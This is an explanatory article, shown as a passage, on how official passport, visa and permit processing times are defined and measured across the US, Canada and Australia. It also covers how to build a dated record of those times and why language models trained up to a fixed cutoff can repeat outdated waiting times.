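# Outdated visa, passport and permit processing times in language model answers

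## What official processing times measure and what a language model stores

Governments publish waiting times for passports, visas and permits, and many revise them every few weeks or months. A language model, the AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text that its developer gathered up to a fixed date. An assistant that answers from that text alone can therefore give an old waiting time as if it were current. Checking such an answer requires knowing which official number it should match, and even a simple question like "How long does a US passport take?" has several correct answers.

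In late 2026, the U.S. State Department's *Get Your Processing Time* listed four to six weeks for routine passport service. This covers a passport agency's review of the application and its documents, but not mailing. The department allows up to two weeks for the application to arrive and up to two more for the finished passport to come back, so an applicant with slow mail in both directions waits 8 to 10 weeks. Afar (2026), a travel magazine, was still reporting four to six weeks, excluding mailing, at the start of December.

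The wait also depends on how much the applicant pays. Expedited service costs an extra $60 and takes two to three weeks, or six to seven with the full allowance for mail. For a further fee, applicants can have the passport sent back in one to three days. People who can prove they are travelling abroad within 14 calendar days can seek an appointment at a passport agency. Staff there sometimes issue the passport the same day, according to Afar.

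*Processing time* is the time an authority says it takes to handle an application after receiving it, usually excluding mailing and the wait for an appointment. *Appointment wait* is the time until an applicant can attend a required interview or appointment. *Total time* is the time from sending the application to holding the document, including mailing and appointments. For a routine US passport, the processing time is 4 to 6 weeks, and the total time is 8 to 10 weeks when the mail is slow.

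### Where the clock starts and stops

Authorities do not all start and stop the processing clock at the same point. For a Canadian passport, it starts when staff receive a complete application and stops when they have printed and verified the passport, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada begins new “30 days or free” guarantee for passport processing* (2026). A complete application consists of the form, the supporting documents, the full fee and a photo that meets the requirements, so the clock does not start if the photo fails.

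Processing times for Canadian visas and residence permits instead end at the decision. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *How are processing times calculated?*, the count starts when an online application is submitted or when a mailed one reaches the mail room. Two people who complete the same form on the same evening can therefore have start dates days apart. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides residence and citizenship applications, also counts from receipt to approval or denial, according to the law firm Adhikari Law.

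Published processing times can also include time spent on appointments. Canada's forecasts for some applications include the time an applicant takes to give biometrics (fingerprints and a photograph), according to the Government of Canada's *Check our current processing times*, although most of that delay is not part of deciding the application.

### Four kinds of published number

Even when it is clear what period an authority's published processing time covers, the figure may be a commitment, a prediction or a description of past cases. A reader given only "20 days" can't tell which.

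A **service standard** is a commitment to finish within a certain time under normal circumstances. The Government of Canada's *Check our service standards* sets 10 business days for passport applications handed in at a passport office or another centre with 10-day service, and 20 for those mailed, submitted online or taken to a regular Service Canada Centre. Canada uses "processing time" here only for the actual time a particular application takes, which officials decline to predict exactly.

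Since 1 April 2026, Canada has automatically refunded the whole passport fee when an application takes more than 30 business days. That limit is a poor estimate of how long a passport takes, since most applications finish within the 10- or 20-day standard. The guarantee excludes urgent and express services, which have their own shorter deadlines and refunds, and applications that staff process in exceptional circumstances (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, 2026). A serious disruption could therefore suspend the guarantee when waits are longest.

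Authorities miss their standards, sometimes by a lot. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada aims to meet its 20-day standard for 90% of certificates of identity, a travel document for some residents who are not citizens, and has reported managing 39%. A briefing note, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *SOCI* (2025), sets standards beside actual times for the department's main immigration programmes as of 30 September 2025:

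| Application | Service standard | Actual processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | 14 days | 63 days |
| Study permit | 60 days | 63 days |
| Work permit | 60 days | 53 days |
| Permanent residence, Canadian Experience Class | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| Permanent residence, provincial nominees (Express Entry) | 6 months | 9 months |

Someone who was told "14 days" for a visitor visa that autumn got the official standard, but the actual wait was seven weeks longer. When officers are working faster than the standard, Canada's online tool displays the standard instead of the shorter time, so a number listed as a processing time may be a commitment rather than the actual wait.

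A **forecast** estimates how long an application will take if it arrives today. Canada bases its forecasts on the number of applications already waiting, the staff available and the number of new applications it expects, and updates them monthly. Forecasts for permanent residence must also fit the government's annual limits on admissions. When ministers change those limits, the forecast can move sharply even if staff work at the same speed. The 2025 briefing note warned of such shifts under the plan for 2026 to 2028. The forecasts don't account for a sudden surge in applications or an urgent change of priorities.

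A **past average** describes applications that an authority has already finished. "Average" usually suggests the arithmetic mean, but the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Visa processing times* uses the median, the middle value when cases are ranked by speed. In October 2026 the median was 28 days for student visas and 112 days for temporary skilled visas, so about half of the applicants in each group waited longer. The median for visitor visas, less than one day, is even easier to misread because it combines two types of visa that are generally quick with a third that can take much longer.

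A **percentile** is the time within which a given share of past applications were processed. The median is the 50th percentile. Where Canada does not publish a forecast, it reports how long it took to process 80% of complete applications, so one applicant in five waited longer. Canada bases this figure on the past six months for permanent residence and the past 8 or 16 weeks for temporary visas and permits, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Improving estimates for application processing times*. US Citizenship and Immigration Services also uses 80%, over six months.

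The choice of measure can greatly change the reported processing time. Suppose an office finishes ten applications in a month, after 20, 22, 25, 26, 28, 30, 35, 50, 90 and 200 days. The median is 29 days, 80% are finished within 50 days, and the mean is almost 53 days. None of these figures includes people who are still waiting, because an application is counted only once someone decides it. Australia lists decisions on older applications among the factors that raise its published times, so an office clearing its backlog can appear to be slowing down.

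### Next available appointment and average wait

Many visas require an interview, and the wait for one can be far longer than any of the processing times above. The US State Department publishes two appointment waits for B-1/B-2 (business and tourism) visas. Financial Express' *US visa wait times for F-1, B1/B2 applicants in 4 Indian cities* (2026) reported that on 17 September 2026 the department listed a 10-month wait for the next available appointment in New Delhi and an average wait of 7.5 months.

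The next available appointment is a forecast of when a person applying now can expect a slot. The average wait measures how long applicants in the previous month waited between paying the visa fee and attending the interview. Consulates keep releasing new slots, and people who already have a date can move to an earlier one, which brings the average down. Those who never move their date may wait longer than the current forecast. The average can therefore be higher or lower than the forecast, and a reader cannot convert one figure into the other.

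The University of Pennsylvania's *U.S. State Department Updates Global Visa Wait Times Website* (2025) dates the detailed averages to April 2025 and explains that the department counts a month as 30 days and a half month as 15. The department publishes the average only for B-1/B-2 visas, and only where the next available appointment is more than three months away. Hindustan Times' *US visa wait times* (2026) reports that the same September table listed waits in New Delhi of two months for student visas and three months for petition-based work visas.

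News reports do not always make the choice of measure plain. After the department's update of 24 November 2026, NDTV Profit's *US Visa Wait Times* (2026) named Mumbai as the Indian city with the longest wait for a visitor visa interview, at 9.5 months. Hindustan Times' *US visa appointments* (2026) named Hyderabad, at 10.5. Both were right: one ranked the cities by average wait and the other by next available appointment. (New Delhi's next available appointment had by then come down to nine months, with the average still at 7.5.)

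As NDTV Profit points out, both figures cover only the wait until the interview. The decision, any further administrative checks and the return of the passport come afterwards. The figures also leave out applicants whose consulate waives the interview.

### Training text, cutoff and web search

A language model learns these numbers from *training text* and does not store them in a dated table. Training text is a very large collection of writing that includes public web pages, material from the developer's partners and text written for training by people or other models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the basic exercise, in which the model receives a piece of text with the next word missing and predicts that word. Its first predictions are close to random. After each attempt, the training process slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the large set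 of numbers that determine its predictions, and this is repeated over millions of sentences. After training on many sentences of the form "routine passport processing takes ... weeks", the model gives some numbers a much higher probability than others of filling the gap.

After training, only the weights remain. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the training text. The company also removes duplicates from that text to reduce the risk that a model will repeat it, so a model can evidently reproduce some passages without a stored copy. The output is also partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a tester who asks about a waiting time once sees only one of the possible replies.

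The *training cutoff* is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for each of its latest Claude models. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training cutoff of July 2025. A model's *effective cutoff*, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, may differ from both.

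Canada's refund guarantee took effect on 1 April 2026, four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, so that model's training data could have included text about it. The September figures for New Delhi came after the cutoffs of all the models just mentioned, so none of them could have learned those figures in training. A newly released model can also lack recent information. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, at least two months after its training text ended.

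An assistant *answers from memory* when it produces a reply from only its weights and the conversation. It *answers with web search* when software looks for relevant pages and passes text from them to the model, along with the user's question, before the model replies. The search does not change the weights, so the model has the newer information only for that conversation. Google describes the search connection for its Gemini models as access to live web content from beyond the knowledge cutoff.

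Whether a model answers from memory or from a web search depends partly on settings. Search is on by default in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*. Developers building on a Gemini model have to add search to the request, and Anthropic notes that an administrator can disable web search for an organisation's use of Claude. The same model may therefore answer a passport question from memory in one product and from the State Department's current page in another. In ChatGPT, cited web sources show that the assistant searched.

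## Building a dated record of official waiting times

Checking a processing time given by an assistant requires knowing what the authority was publishing at different times, whether the assistant answered from memory or from a web search. A *dated record* is a table of official times, each with its publication date and source. Someone told that a routine US passport takes 10 to 13 weeks can look up that figure and find that it was official for part of 2023 and has been wrong since October of that year.

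### What each row needs

The first step is to narrow the question until only one official number can answer it. For example, "the next available appointment in Mumbai for a B-1/B-2 visa, interview required" has one answer at a time. "The wait for a US visa in India" is too broad because the State Department lists five Indian posts, several classes of visa and, for visitors, two different measures.

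Each row should give the figure as the authority published it, with its unit and both ends of any range. It should also give the publication date, the period the figure describes, which part of the process is counted and where the checker found the figure. The publication date and the period are easy to confuse, and they can be a year or more apart. Canada's actual work-permit time of 53 days on 30 September 2025, for example, can fill one row, but at least one later row is needed to show how quickly that figure goes out of date.

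The authority's own page is the best source, but such pages often show only the current figure. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, may have older versions. Some authorities also list past times. For example, Sumter Clerk's *Effective October 2nd, 2023, the US Department of State Passport Services has* (2023), a county clerk's notice, linked to a page of current and previous passport times. The next best sources are audits and briefings for legislators, followed by law firms and newspapers that copy official tables.

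Copies of official waiting times need checking, especially blank cells, because a blank does not mean a wait of zero. In December 2025 the news site India.com, in *US visa wait times for Indians drop sharply* (2025), took an "N/A" for visitor visas in Chennai to mean that the wait had fallen. This happened to fit, since Chennai's next available appointment was three months away, just too soon for the State Department to list an average, according to BAL (2025). That source is one of the monthly notices in which the immigration law firm Berry Appleman & Leiden reprints part of the department's table. In August 2026 the table listed an average wait of seven months for Chennai but no next available appointment. According to BAL (2026), such gaps may reflect pauses or suspensions at the post.

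### US passports since 2019

The Congressional Research Service (2023) gives the published passport processing times for December 2019 and early 2023. The clerk's notice gives them for October 2023, and the National Law Review for December 2023. The latest figures are in Afar's *New Passport Agencies Are Coming to These 6 U.S. Cities* (2026).

| Date | Routine | Expedited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
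| December 2019 | 6–8 weeks | 2–3 weeks | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2023 | 6–9 weeks | 3–5 weeks | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2023 | 10–13 weeks | 7–9 weeks | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 October 2023 | 8–11 weeks | 5–7 weeks | Sumter Clerk |
| 18 December 2023 | 6–8 weeks | 2–3 weeks | National Law Review |
| About 1 December 2026 | 4–6 weeks | 2–3 weeks | Afar |

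Between January and March 2023, the routine time rose from 6–9 weeks to 10–13 weeks. It was still 10–13 weeks in August and next changed on 2 October, so that figure was correct for about six months. Eleven weeks after the October change, the official time returned to its December 2019 level.

At a congressional hearing in June 2023, Rena Bitter, then the assistant secretary of state in charge of passports, gave several reasons for the delays. Passport staff had left after the pandemic began, those who remained had to work in person, and people who had put off travelling were applying all at once, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Passport Processing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the staff shortage to a hiring freeze in fiscal year 2017. The processing times published in December 2019, two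 years after that freeze, gave no sign of the later delays.

GAO also measured the slowdown, finding that in fiscal 2023 routine applications took over four weeks longer than before the pandemic and expedited ones over two weeks longer. The published expedited range rose much more, from 2–3 weeks to 7–9. These figures need not conflict, since fiscal 2023 includes the months before March as well as the peak, and a department under pressure may well publish a cautious range. But it would be a mistake to fill a gap in the published series by adding GAO's increase to the 2019 figure.

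The routine time kept falling after December 2023, and GAO later reported 4 to 6 weeks, which still applied in December 2026. Lower demand does not explain the drop, because the State Department issued a record 27.3 million passport documents in fiscal 2025 and 25.3 million in fiscal 2026, according to Afar, while publishing shorter times than in 2019. Online renewal, which became widely available in September 2024 and now accounts for more than half of all renewals, may have helped.

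The table has no entries between December 2019 and January 2023, and passport times during the pandemic could have been very different from those before and after. A checker needs archived pages from those years before calling an unfamiliar figure invented. The times in the last three rows exclude mailing, according to their sources, and a checker should also confirm from an archived page that the 2019 times did too.

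Even a complete record can't always show how old the information in an answer is. Expedited service took 2 to 3 weeks in December 2019, December 2023 and December 2026. A model that gives this figure may have learned it from text of almost any age, although text from the spring of 2023 would have given a quite different figure.

### Visitor visas: the yearly averages

GAO's post *Long Visa Wait Times May Be Affecting Lucrative U.S. Tourism Industry* (14 October 2026) has the longest comparison over time for visitor visas. The average interview wait across all countries rose from 26 days in fiscal 2019 to 201 days in fiscal 2025. In Colombia it had reached 597 days.

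GAO puts much of this down to staffing. The number of consular officers working on temporary visas fell from 1,342 in fiscal 2024 to 904 in fiscal 2025. *Nonimmigrant Visas*, the GAO report behind the post, attributes the drop to hiring freezes and attrition. Applications rose slightly in the same period, from 13.29 million to 13.54 million, so the number per officer rose from about 9,900 to about 15,000. Since fiscal 2023, the department has not completed its yearly exercise for matching staff to workload at each consulate.

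A simple example shows why a cut like this can have such a large effect. Suppose a consulate interviews 1,000 people a week, receives 1,000 applications a week and has 10,000 people waiting. A new applicant waits 10 weeks. If the consulate loses a third of its officers, the same queue takes 15 weeks to clear, and it also grows by about 333 people a week. Three months later, the published wait is more than 21 weeks, more than double the original, even though demand hasn't changed.

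The country figures roughly fit this pattern. India had 21,401 applications per officer in fiscal 2025 and an average wait of 346 days, up from 42 days before the pandemic, according to NDTV's *346 Days And Counting*. Mexico had a similar load and a wait of 283 days. Officers in Brazil each had nearly 30% more applications than those in China, yet applicants waited 32 days in Brazil and 34 in China. A consulate that keeps up with applications has a short wait even if it barely keeps up, but once it falls behind, the wait can keep growing indefinitely. GAO also found other constraints in India, including too few interview windows in New Delhi and agents who reserve appointment slots and sell them.

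The 2025 staff cut cannot fully explain India's visa waits, because the longest came earlier. In late 2022, Outlook Business' *Wait Time For US Visa Application Rises To 3 Years* listed 999 days for Mumbai and more than 900 for each of the four other Indian posts. That November, the State Department's global median was seven weeks, according to *Nonimmigrant Visa Backlog Is Shrinking, State Department Official Says* (Barros, 2022). Applying that median to Mumbai would have underestimated the wait by about two and a half years.

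The choice between median and mean also matters. The think tank IFP has tracked official visa waits since July 2022, and its *High-Skilled Immigration* finds that the average across consulates never fell below two months between then and April 2025. That is compatible with a median of seven weeks, because a few consulates with very long waits raise the average without changing the median.

Changes to the rules about who needs an interview may have added to the queue in 2025. *A Better Way on Immigration*, from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, links such changes, including interviews for children, to a 95% rise in the average visitor-visa wait between 7 January and 20 November 2025. This link is hard to judge because the latest rules on interview waivers took effect on 1 October and so applied only in the last seven weeks of that period.

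#### A new report with an old number

A figure's publication date can be far from the period it describes, as the waiting times for Colombia show. Spectrum News' *Planning to go to the World Cup?* (2025) found a wait of 398 days on the US embassy in Bogotá's website in May 2025. BAL's notices put the average there at 10.5 months in March 2026, 12 in April and 11 in August. On 11 October, Martínez's *Espera para cita de visa gringa en Bogotá llega a siete meses* (2026) gave the wait as seven months, or 210 days using the department's 30-day month.

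GAO published its figure of 597 days three days later. The figure was correct for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but it was 387 days longer than the wait reported that week. A reader who chose the newest source would have picked the worst figure for planning. NDTV says that India's 346 days is also a historical average and does not describe the wait of someone who applies now.

It is less clear why Colombia's wait shrank. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the department was looking for ways to run double shifts at some embassies, and gave Colombia as an example of the need. GAO lists interviewing in shifts and working on Saturdays among the practices that officials believed had reduced waits.

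### Mumbai month by month

A yearly average leaves out most of the changes an applicant would notice. The department's regular updates show how the visitor-visa wait in Mumbai changed through 2026. BAL's notices cover March to August. The other rows come from news outlets that copied the official table: Business Today (2025), India.com, Raj (2026) in *US visa*, NDTV (2026), Financial Express, and Hindustan Times, including its *US visa wait times for Indians rise*.

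| State Department update | Average wait (months) | Next available appointment (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Business Today |
| Early December 2025 | 9.5 | not given | *US visa wait times for Indians drop sharply* |
| 14 January 2026 | about 2.5 | nearly 7 | Raj |
| 13 February 2026 | 9.5 | not given | NDTV |
| 27 March 2026 | 9 | 9 | BAL |
| 15 April 2026 | 7 | 7.5 | BAL |
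| 18 May 2026 | 7.5 | 7.5 | BAL |
| 18 June 2026 | 9.5 | 10 | BAL |
| 21 July 2026 | 11 | 8.5 | BAL |
| 17 August 2026 | 14 | 14 | BAL |
| 17 September 2026 | 11 | 11.5 | Financial Express |
| 21 October 2026 | 12.5 | 12 | Hindustan Times |
| 24 November 2026 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Hindustan Times |

The forecast wait for the next available appointment changed most between 21 July and 17 August, when it rose from 8.5 months to 14. A forecast can fall when a consulate releases new slots and rise again as people book them. That may have happened in Mumbai, but the notices don't include a reason for the change.

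January's average is probably not a copying mistake, even though it sits between two readings of 9.5, because the averages at other Indian posts were also low that month. New Delhi's was 2 months in BAL (2026), from the same January update, and 6.5 in February. Hyderabad's went from 2.5 to 7.5. Whatever lowered the January averages had much less effect on the wait for new applicants. An archived copy of the official page would still be more useful for this row than for any other.

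The day of each update matters as well as the month, because the 2026 updates in the table are between 19 and 42 days apart. The March figure was current for less than three weeks, while the February figure was current for six weeks.

Mixing the two columns would produce changes that never happened. In November 2025, New Delhi had an average wait of 3.5 months and a next available appointment 10 months away. In Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, the figures were 7.5 and 16 months. The average can also be the longer of the two. In the 29 July table, as reported in a notice by BAL (2025), Hermosillo, also in Mexico, had an average wait of 18.5 months and a next available appointment 5.5 months away. Someone who copied Hermosillo's average one month and its next available appointment the following month would record a fall of 13 months even if neither figure had changed.

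Older text makes the mistake easier to make because, until April 2025, the department published only the estimate for the next available appointment. It then added the average to its table (BAL, 2025). A record that spans that date should therefore use the next-available estimate throughout.

### How wrong an old figure would have been

With a dated record, the error of an outdated figure is a subtraction:

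error = old figure − figure in force on the day of the question

A positive result means the old figure is too long, and a negative result means it is too short. For a range, the calculation applies to each end separately. If no row is exactly 3, 6 or 12 months old, the calculation uses the nearest one.

The table applies this to two series for visitor visas, one for routine passports, and one for the next available appointment in Hyderabad for petition-based work visas. The wait for that appointment was 2 months in November 2025, 3 in May 2026, 4.5 in August and 6.5 in November.

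| Series and day of the question | Correct figure | 3 months old | 6 months old | About 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine US passport, 18 December 2023 | 6–8 weeks | 4–5 weeks too long | 4–5 weeks too long | 0–1 week too long |
| Mumbai, visitor visa, average wait, 24 November 2026 | 9.5 months | 4.5 months too long | 2 months too short | correct |
| Hyderabad, work visa, next available, 24 November 2026 | 6.5 months | 2 months too short | 3.5 months too short | 4.5 months too short |
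| Ho Chi Minh City, visitor visa, next available, 17 August 2026 | 1 month | correct | 0.5–1 month too short | 1 month too short |

The error grows with the age of the figure in Hyderabad, where the wait kept rising, and very slightly in Ho Chi Minh City. In January 2026 BAL expected work-visa waits to lengthen because the department had just extended its review of online presence to all applicants for the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. Hyderabad's increase fits that forecast, but the rule alone does not explain it, because Mumbai's wait rose only from about one month in January to 2.5 months in November under the same rule.

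When a waiting time rises and then falls back, an older figure can be more accurate than a newer one. For passports and for Mumbai, the year-old figure was the most accurate of the three. The passport figure from January 2023, before the rise, was closer to the actual December time than the one from September. In Mumbai, the average had returned to 9.5 months after a peak of 14.

Asking on a single day gives a small sample, so it is better to run the calculation for every possible pair of rows. Mumbai's next-available column has seven pairs about three months apart. The older figure was off by 2.6 months on average and was too short in six of the seven. In the four pairs about six months apart, the older figure was also off by 2.6 months on average, and it was too short every time. But the pairs overlap, and they all come from a year in which the wait mostly rose, so these averages are weak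 evidence about the next year.

A memorised figure stays the same while the correct one changes, so its error depends on the day someone asks. Mumbai's next-available figure on 15 April 2026 was 7.5 months. That was still correct after the May update, but it was 2.5 months too short in June, 1 in July, 6.5 in August, 4 in September, 4.5 in October and 2 in November. A tester would have thought the same answer slightly off in July and useless in August.

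In Chennai, an outdated waiting time could be too high or too low. The wait for the next available visitor appointment was 13.5 months in April 2025, but had fallen to 1.5 months by 14 January 2026 and risen to 7.5 months by September 2026. An assistant repeating the April figure in January would have overstated the wait by a year, and one repeating the January figure in September would have understated it by six months.

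Some official waiting times hardly change. The visitor-visa forecast for Ho Chi Minh City stayed between zero and one month in every reading that BAL published from April 2025 to August 2026. A model with a year-old figure for that post would look almost up to date, as would one whose figure for expedited passports dates from December 2023. To find out whether a model's knowledge is old, a tester needs series whose official figure changed between the model's training cutoff and the day of the question.

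## How training leaves a model with an old figure

For about six months of 2023, the official processing time for a routine US passport was 10 to 13 weeks. By late 2026 it was less than half that. A model whose training text runs into 2026 may have learned both figures and can still answer with the older one. Researchers have traced how this happens with other changing facts, mostly who holds a particular post, so applying their findings to processing times is partly inference.

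### From an undated sentence to an old answer

The problem starts with sentences such as "Routine service currently takes 10 to 13 weeks." That was true when it was written, but the sentence doesn't include the date. The page may carry one, but training generally ignores it. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) found that only about 3.9% of the sentences in a large news collection named a year between 2010 and 2018. A passport authority has little reason to name the year on its official page either, because it replaces the old figure with each update.

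Training text mixes sentences written in many different years. Developers take much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined RedPajama, an open collection of training text that included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Even so, over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the collection were versions from before 2023. One reason was that newly gathered web pages include a lot of old material. The other was that software for deleting duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so several copies of an old version could remain alongside a single copy of the newest.

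Cheng and colleagues showed this for Wikipedia. Passport times probably have the same problem, since blogs, law firms and local offices copy the official figure and may never update it. The county clerk's October 2023 notice, which gives 8 to 11 weeks, is one such page.

A backlog may make the imbalance worse. The delays of 2023 led to a congressional hearing and affected many people's travel plans, while the return to 6–8 weeks that December gave journalists much less to write about. This is an inference, because none of these studies counted articles about waiting times. The nearest evidence comes from Dhingra and colleagues, whose model trained without dates often gave the more common or newsworthy of several names. It named Michael Bloomberg as head of New York City's government in 2016, after he had left office, and Theresa May as head of the UK government in 2011, before she took office.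 Prominence can therefore favour a newer answer as well as an older one.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text, a pattern that emerges early in training. The paper compared different facts, so it doesn't establish that a model will give the most frequent of several competing answers to one question.

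For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared models' replies with the correct answer for each year. Replies from Llama 2, a Meta model whose training text ended in September 2022, best matched the answers for 2019. The researchers suspected that the training text did not yet contain much about recent years, but they did not test this. They also discarded nine in ten of the questions with numerical or very common answers, so their result is weak evidence about numerical answers.

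A model may give an old answer because it lacks the newer fact or because the older one outweighs it. To separate the two, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names in 8,746 cases where a post had passed from one person to another. With no date in the question, the old name scored higher in 53% to 54% of cases. The researchers then kept only the cases in which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability once the question included a suitable date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model favoured the old name when the question had no date.

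Starting the question with a date restored the new name in 61% to 81% of those conflicts. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. Including a date in a question about passport times may therefore help more than asking for the "current" time. But the experiment scored two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, no change in wording consistently produced the newer name.

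Hossain and colleagues showed that a model can contain both an old and a new answer and still give the old one. They suggest this happens because older facts appear more often in training text, but they tested that only indirectly. The same explanation is plausible for waiting times, but it is still an inference.

#### Would dating the training text help?

To address the problem of undated sentences, Dhingra and colleagues trained one model on news from 2010 to 2018 with the year placed before each passage, and another on the same news without years. On facts from those years, the model trained with years scored 29.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scored 28.1. On facts from 2019 and 2020, they scored 22.2 and 19.8 respectively. The gain for the later years came from facts that had stayed the same, since none of the study's models could predict facts that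 changed after 2018.

A year would also be too coarse a label for passport times. Routine service had at least four official times in 2023, and a model that had learned each of them with the label "2023" could not put them in order.

### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one

*Dated Data* introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. To find it, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity is low when a model gives the words of a text a high probability, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

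The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was around the middle of 2019, even though its training text included the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia almost exactly, and the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. When developers removed the repeats and retrained the model, the effective cutoff moved earlier, which shows that including the newest version once was not enough to make it dominant.

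van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the same method to newer models. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a training cutoff of December 2023, it pointed to May 2019, a gap of 55 months. They count such gaps as errors, because they want to recover the training cutoff itself. Their own method checks whether a model continues a phrase such as "In 2022 there" with a past or a present verb, and it came within 10 months of the cutoff on average. The two results are compatible. A model can have text from 2023 and still match the 2019 versions of many Wikipedia pages best, and for a waiting time the second fact matters more.

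The perplexity method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates after which the scores dropped sharply. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

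| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Drops in score | Cutoff given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023, and to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops reflect separate stages of training. That may be right, but models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023, which could as easily come from a shared source of web text or a change in the difficulty of the questions. The last drop is better evidence of when a model's training text ends.

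A model's waiting times may be even older than that date suggests. A question about an event, such as who died on a certain day, has one lasting answer, so a correct reply shows only that some text from that period was in the training data. Passport processing times change, so the training data can contain several competing answers. A model could recall many events of late 2024 and still give a passport time from 2023.

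The date when a model's knowledge runs out can also differ by subject. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, extend this kind of test to September 2026 with 9,000 questions about finance, 200 for each month. They measure the month in which a model's accuracy starts to fall and the month in which it reaches its lower level, and they examine four kinds of financial information separately. A tester could likewise test passports, visas and work permits separately.

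### How old the figure is when someone asks

The age of a memorised figure has two parts:

age at use = (release date − effective cutoff) + (date of question − release date)

The release date cancels out when the two parts are added, but keeping them separate is useful because the first is fixed on the day the model comes out, while the second grows for as long as people use the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 has a stated cutoff in June 2026, and Anthropic released it on 1 September. Suppose its effective cutoff for visa waits is 30 June and someone asks about Hyderabad on 24 November. The release came 63 days after the cutoff and the question 84 days after the release, so the model's information is 147 days old. The last wait in the dated record before the cutoff was 3 months, for a work-visa appointment in May. The correct figure on 24 November was 6.5 months.

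That calculation assumes the stated cutoff is accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues measured an effective cutoff about ten months earlier than the stated one. The same gap in Fable 5.1 would make the figure about 450 days (15 months) old. The ten-month gap was measured on a different model and subject, so this only illustrates how much the figure's age depends on the effective cutoff.

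A figure can also be newer than the model's stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers state cutoffs as guidance and don't guarantee them. When the researchers told a GPT-4o model that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it gave the date of that month's meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit in October. The model's release date is a firmer limit if its weights stay the same, though a company can still add later facts through the system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before a conversation.

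Paleka and colleagues also found that the gap between a model's training cutoff and its release is shrinking. It was about ten months for GPT-4o's August 2024 version and about two for Claude Fable 5.1. As it shrinks, a larger share of a figure's age comes from people continuing to use the same model after its release.

#### Why the model can't do this calculation alone

The weights stay the same after training, so they cannot contain the date of a later question. If the product doesn't supply that date, the model must infer it from its training text. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked two versions of the open model OLMo 2 for the current year, both answered 2023 every time. That was the most common year in the example conversations from the final stages of their training. A model that mistakes its training cutoff for the present would assume the Hyderabad figure is recent.

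Giving a model the current date solves part of the problem. In the same study, putting a year in the system prompt changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of cases but changed the verb test result in only 1.7%. The model would also need its effective cutoff, and the cutoff dates that models report are unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the measured date.

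### Signs of changed facts inside six models

A model might still contain some sign that a fact has changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for one using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, organisation chairs and company owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. The researchers asked six open models the questions and compared each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the post. The models had cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

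The answers were sorted into five "knowledge states". The examples below come from Llama 2, and the last column gives the combined counts for all six models.

| State | Changed since cutoff? | What the model gives | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Mark Carney, Bank of England, 2014 | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (Sharp) | 1,903 |
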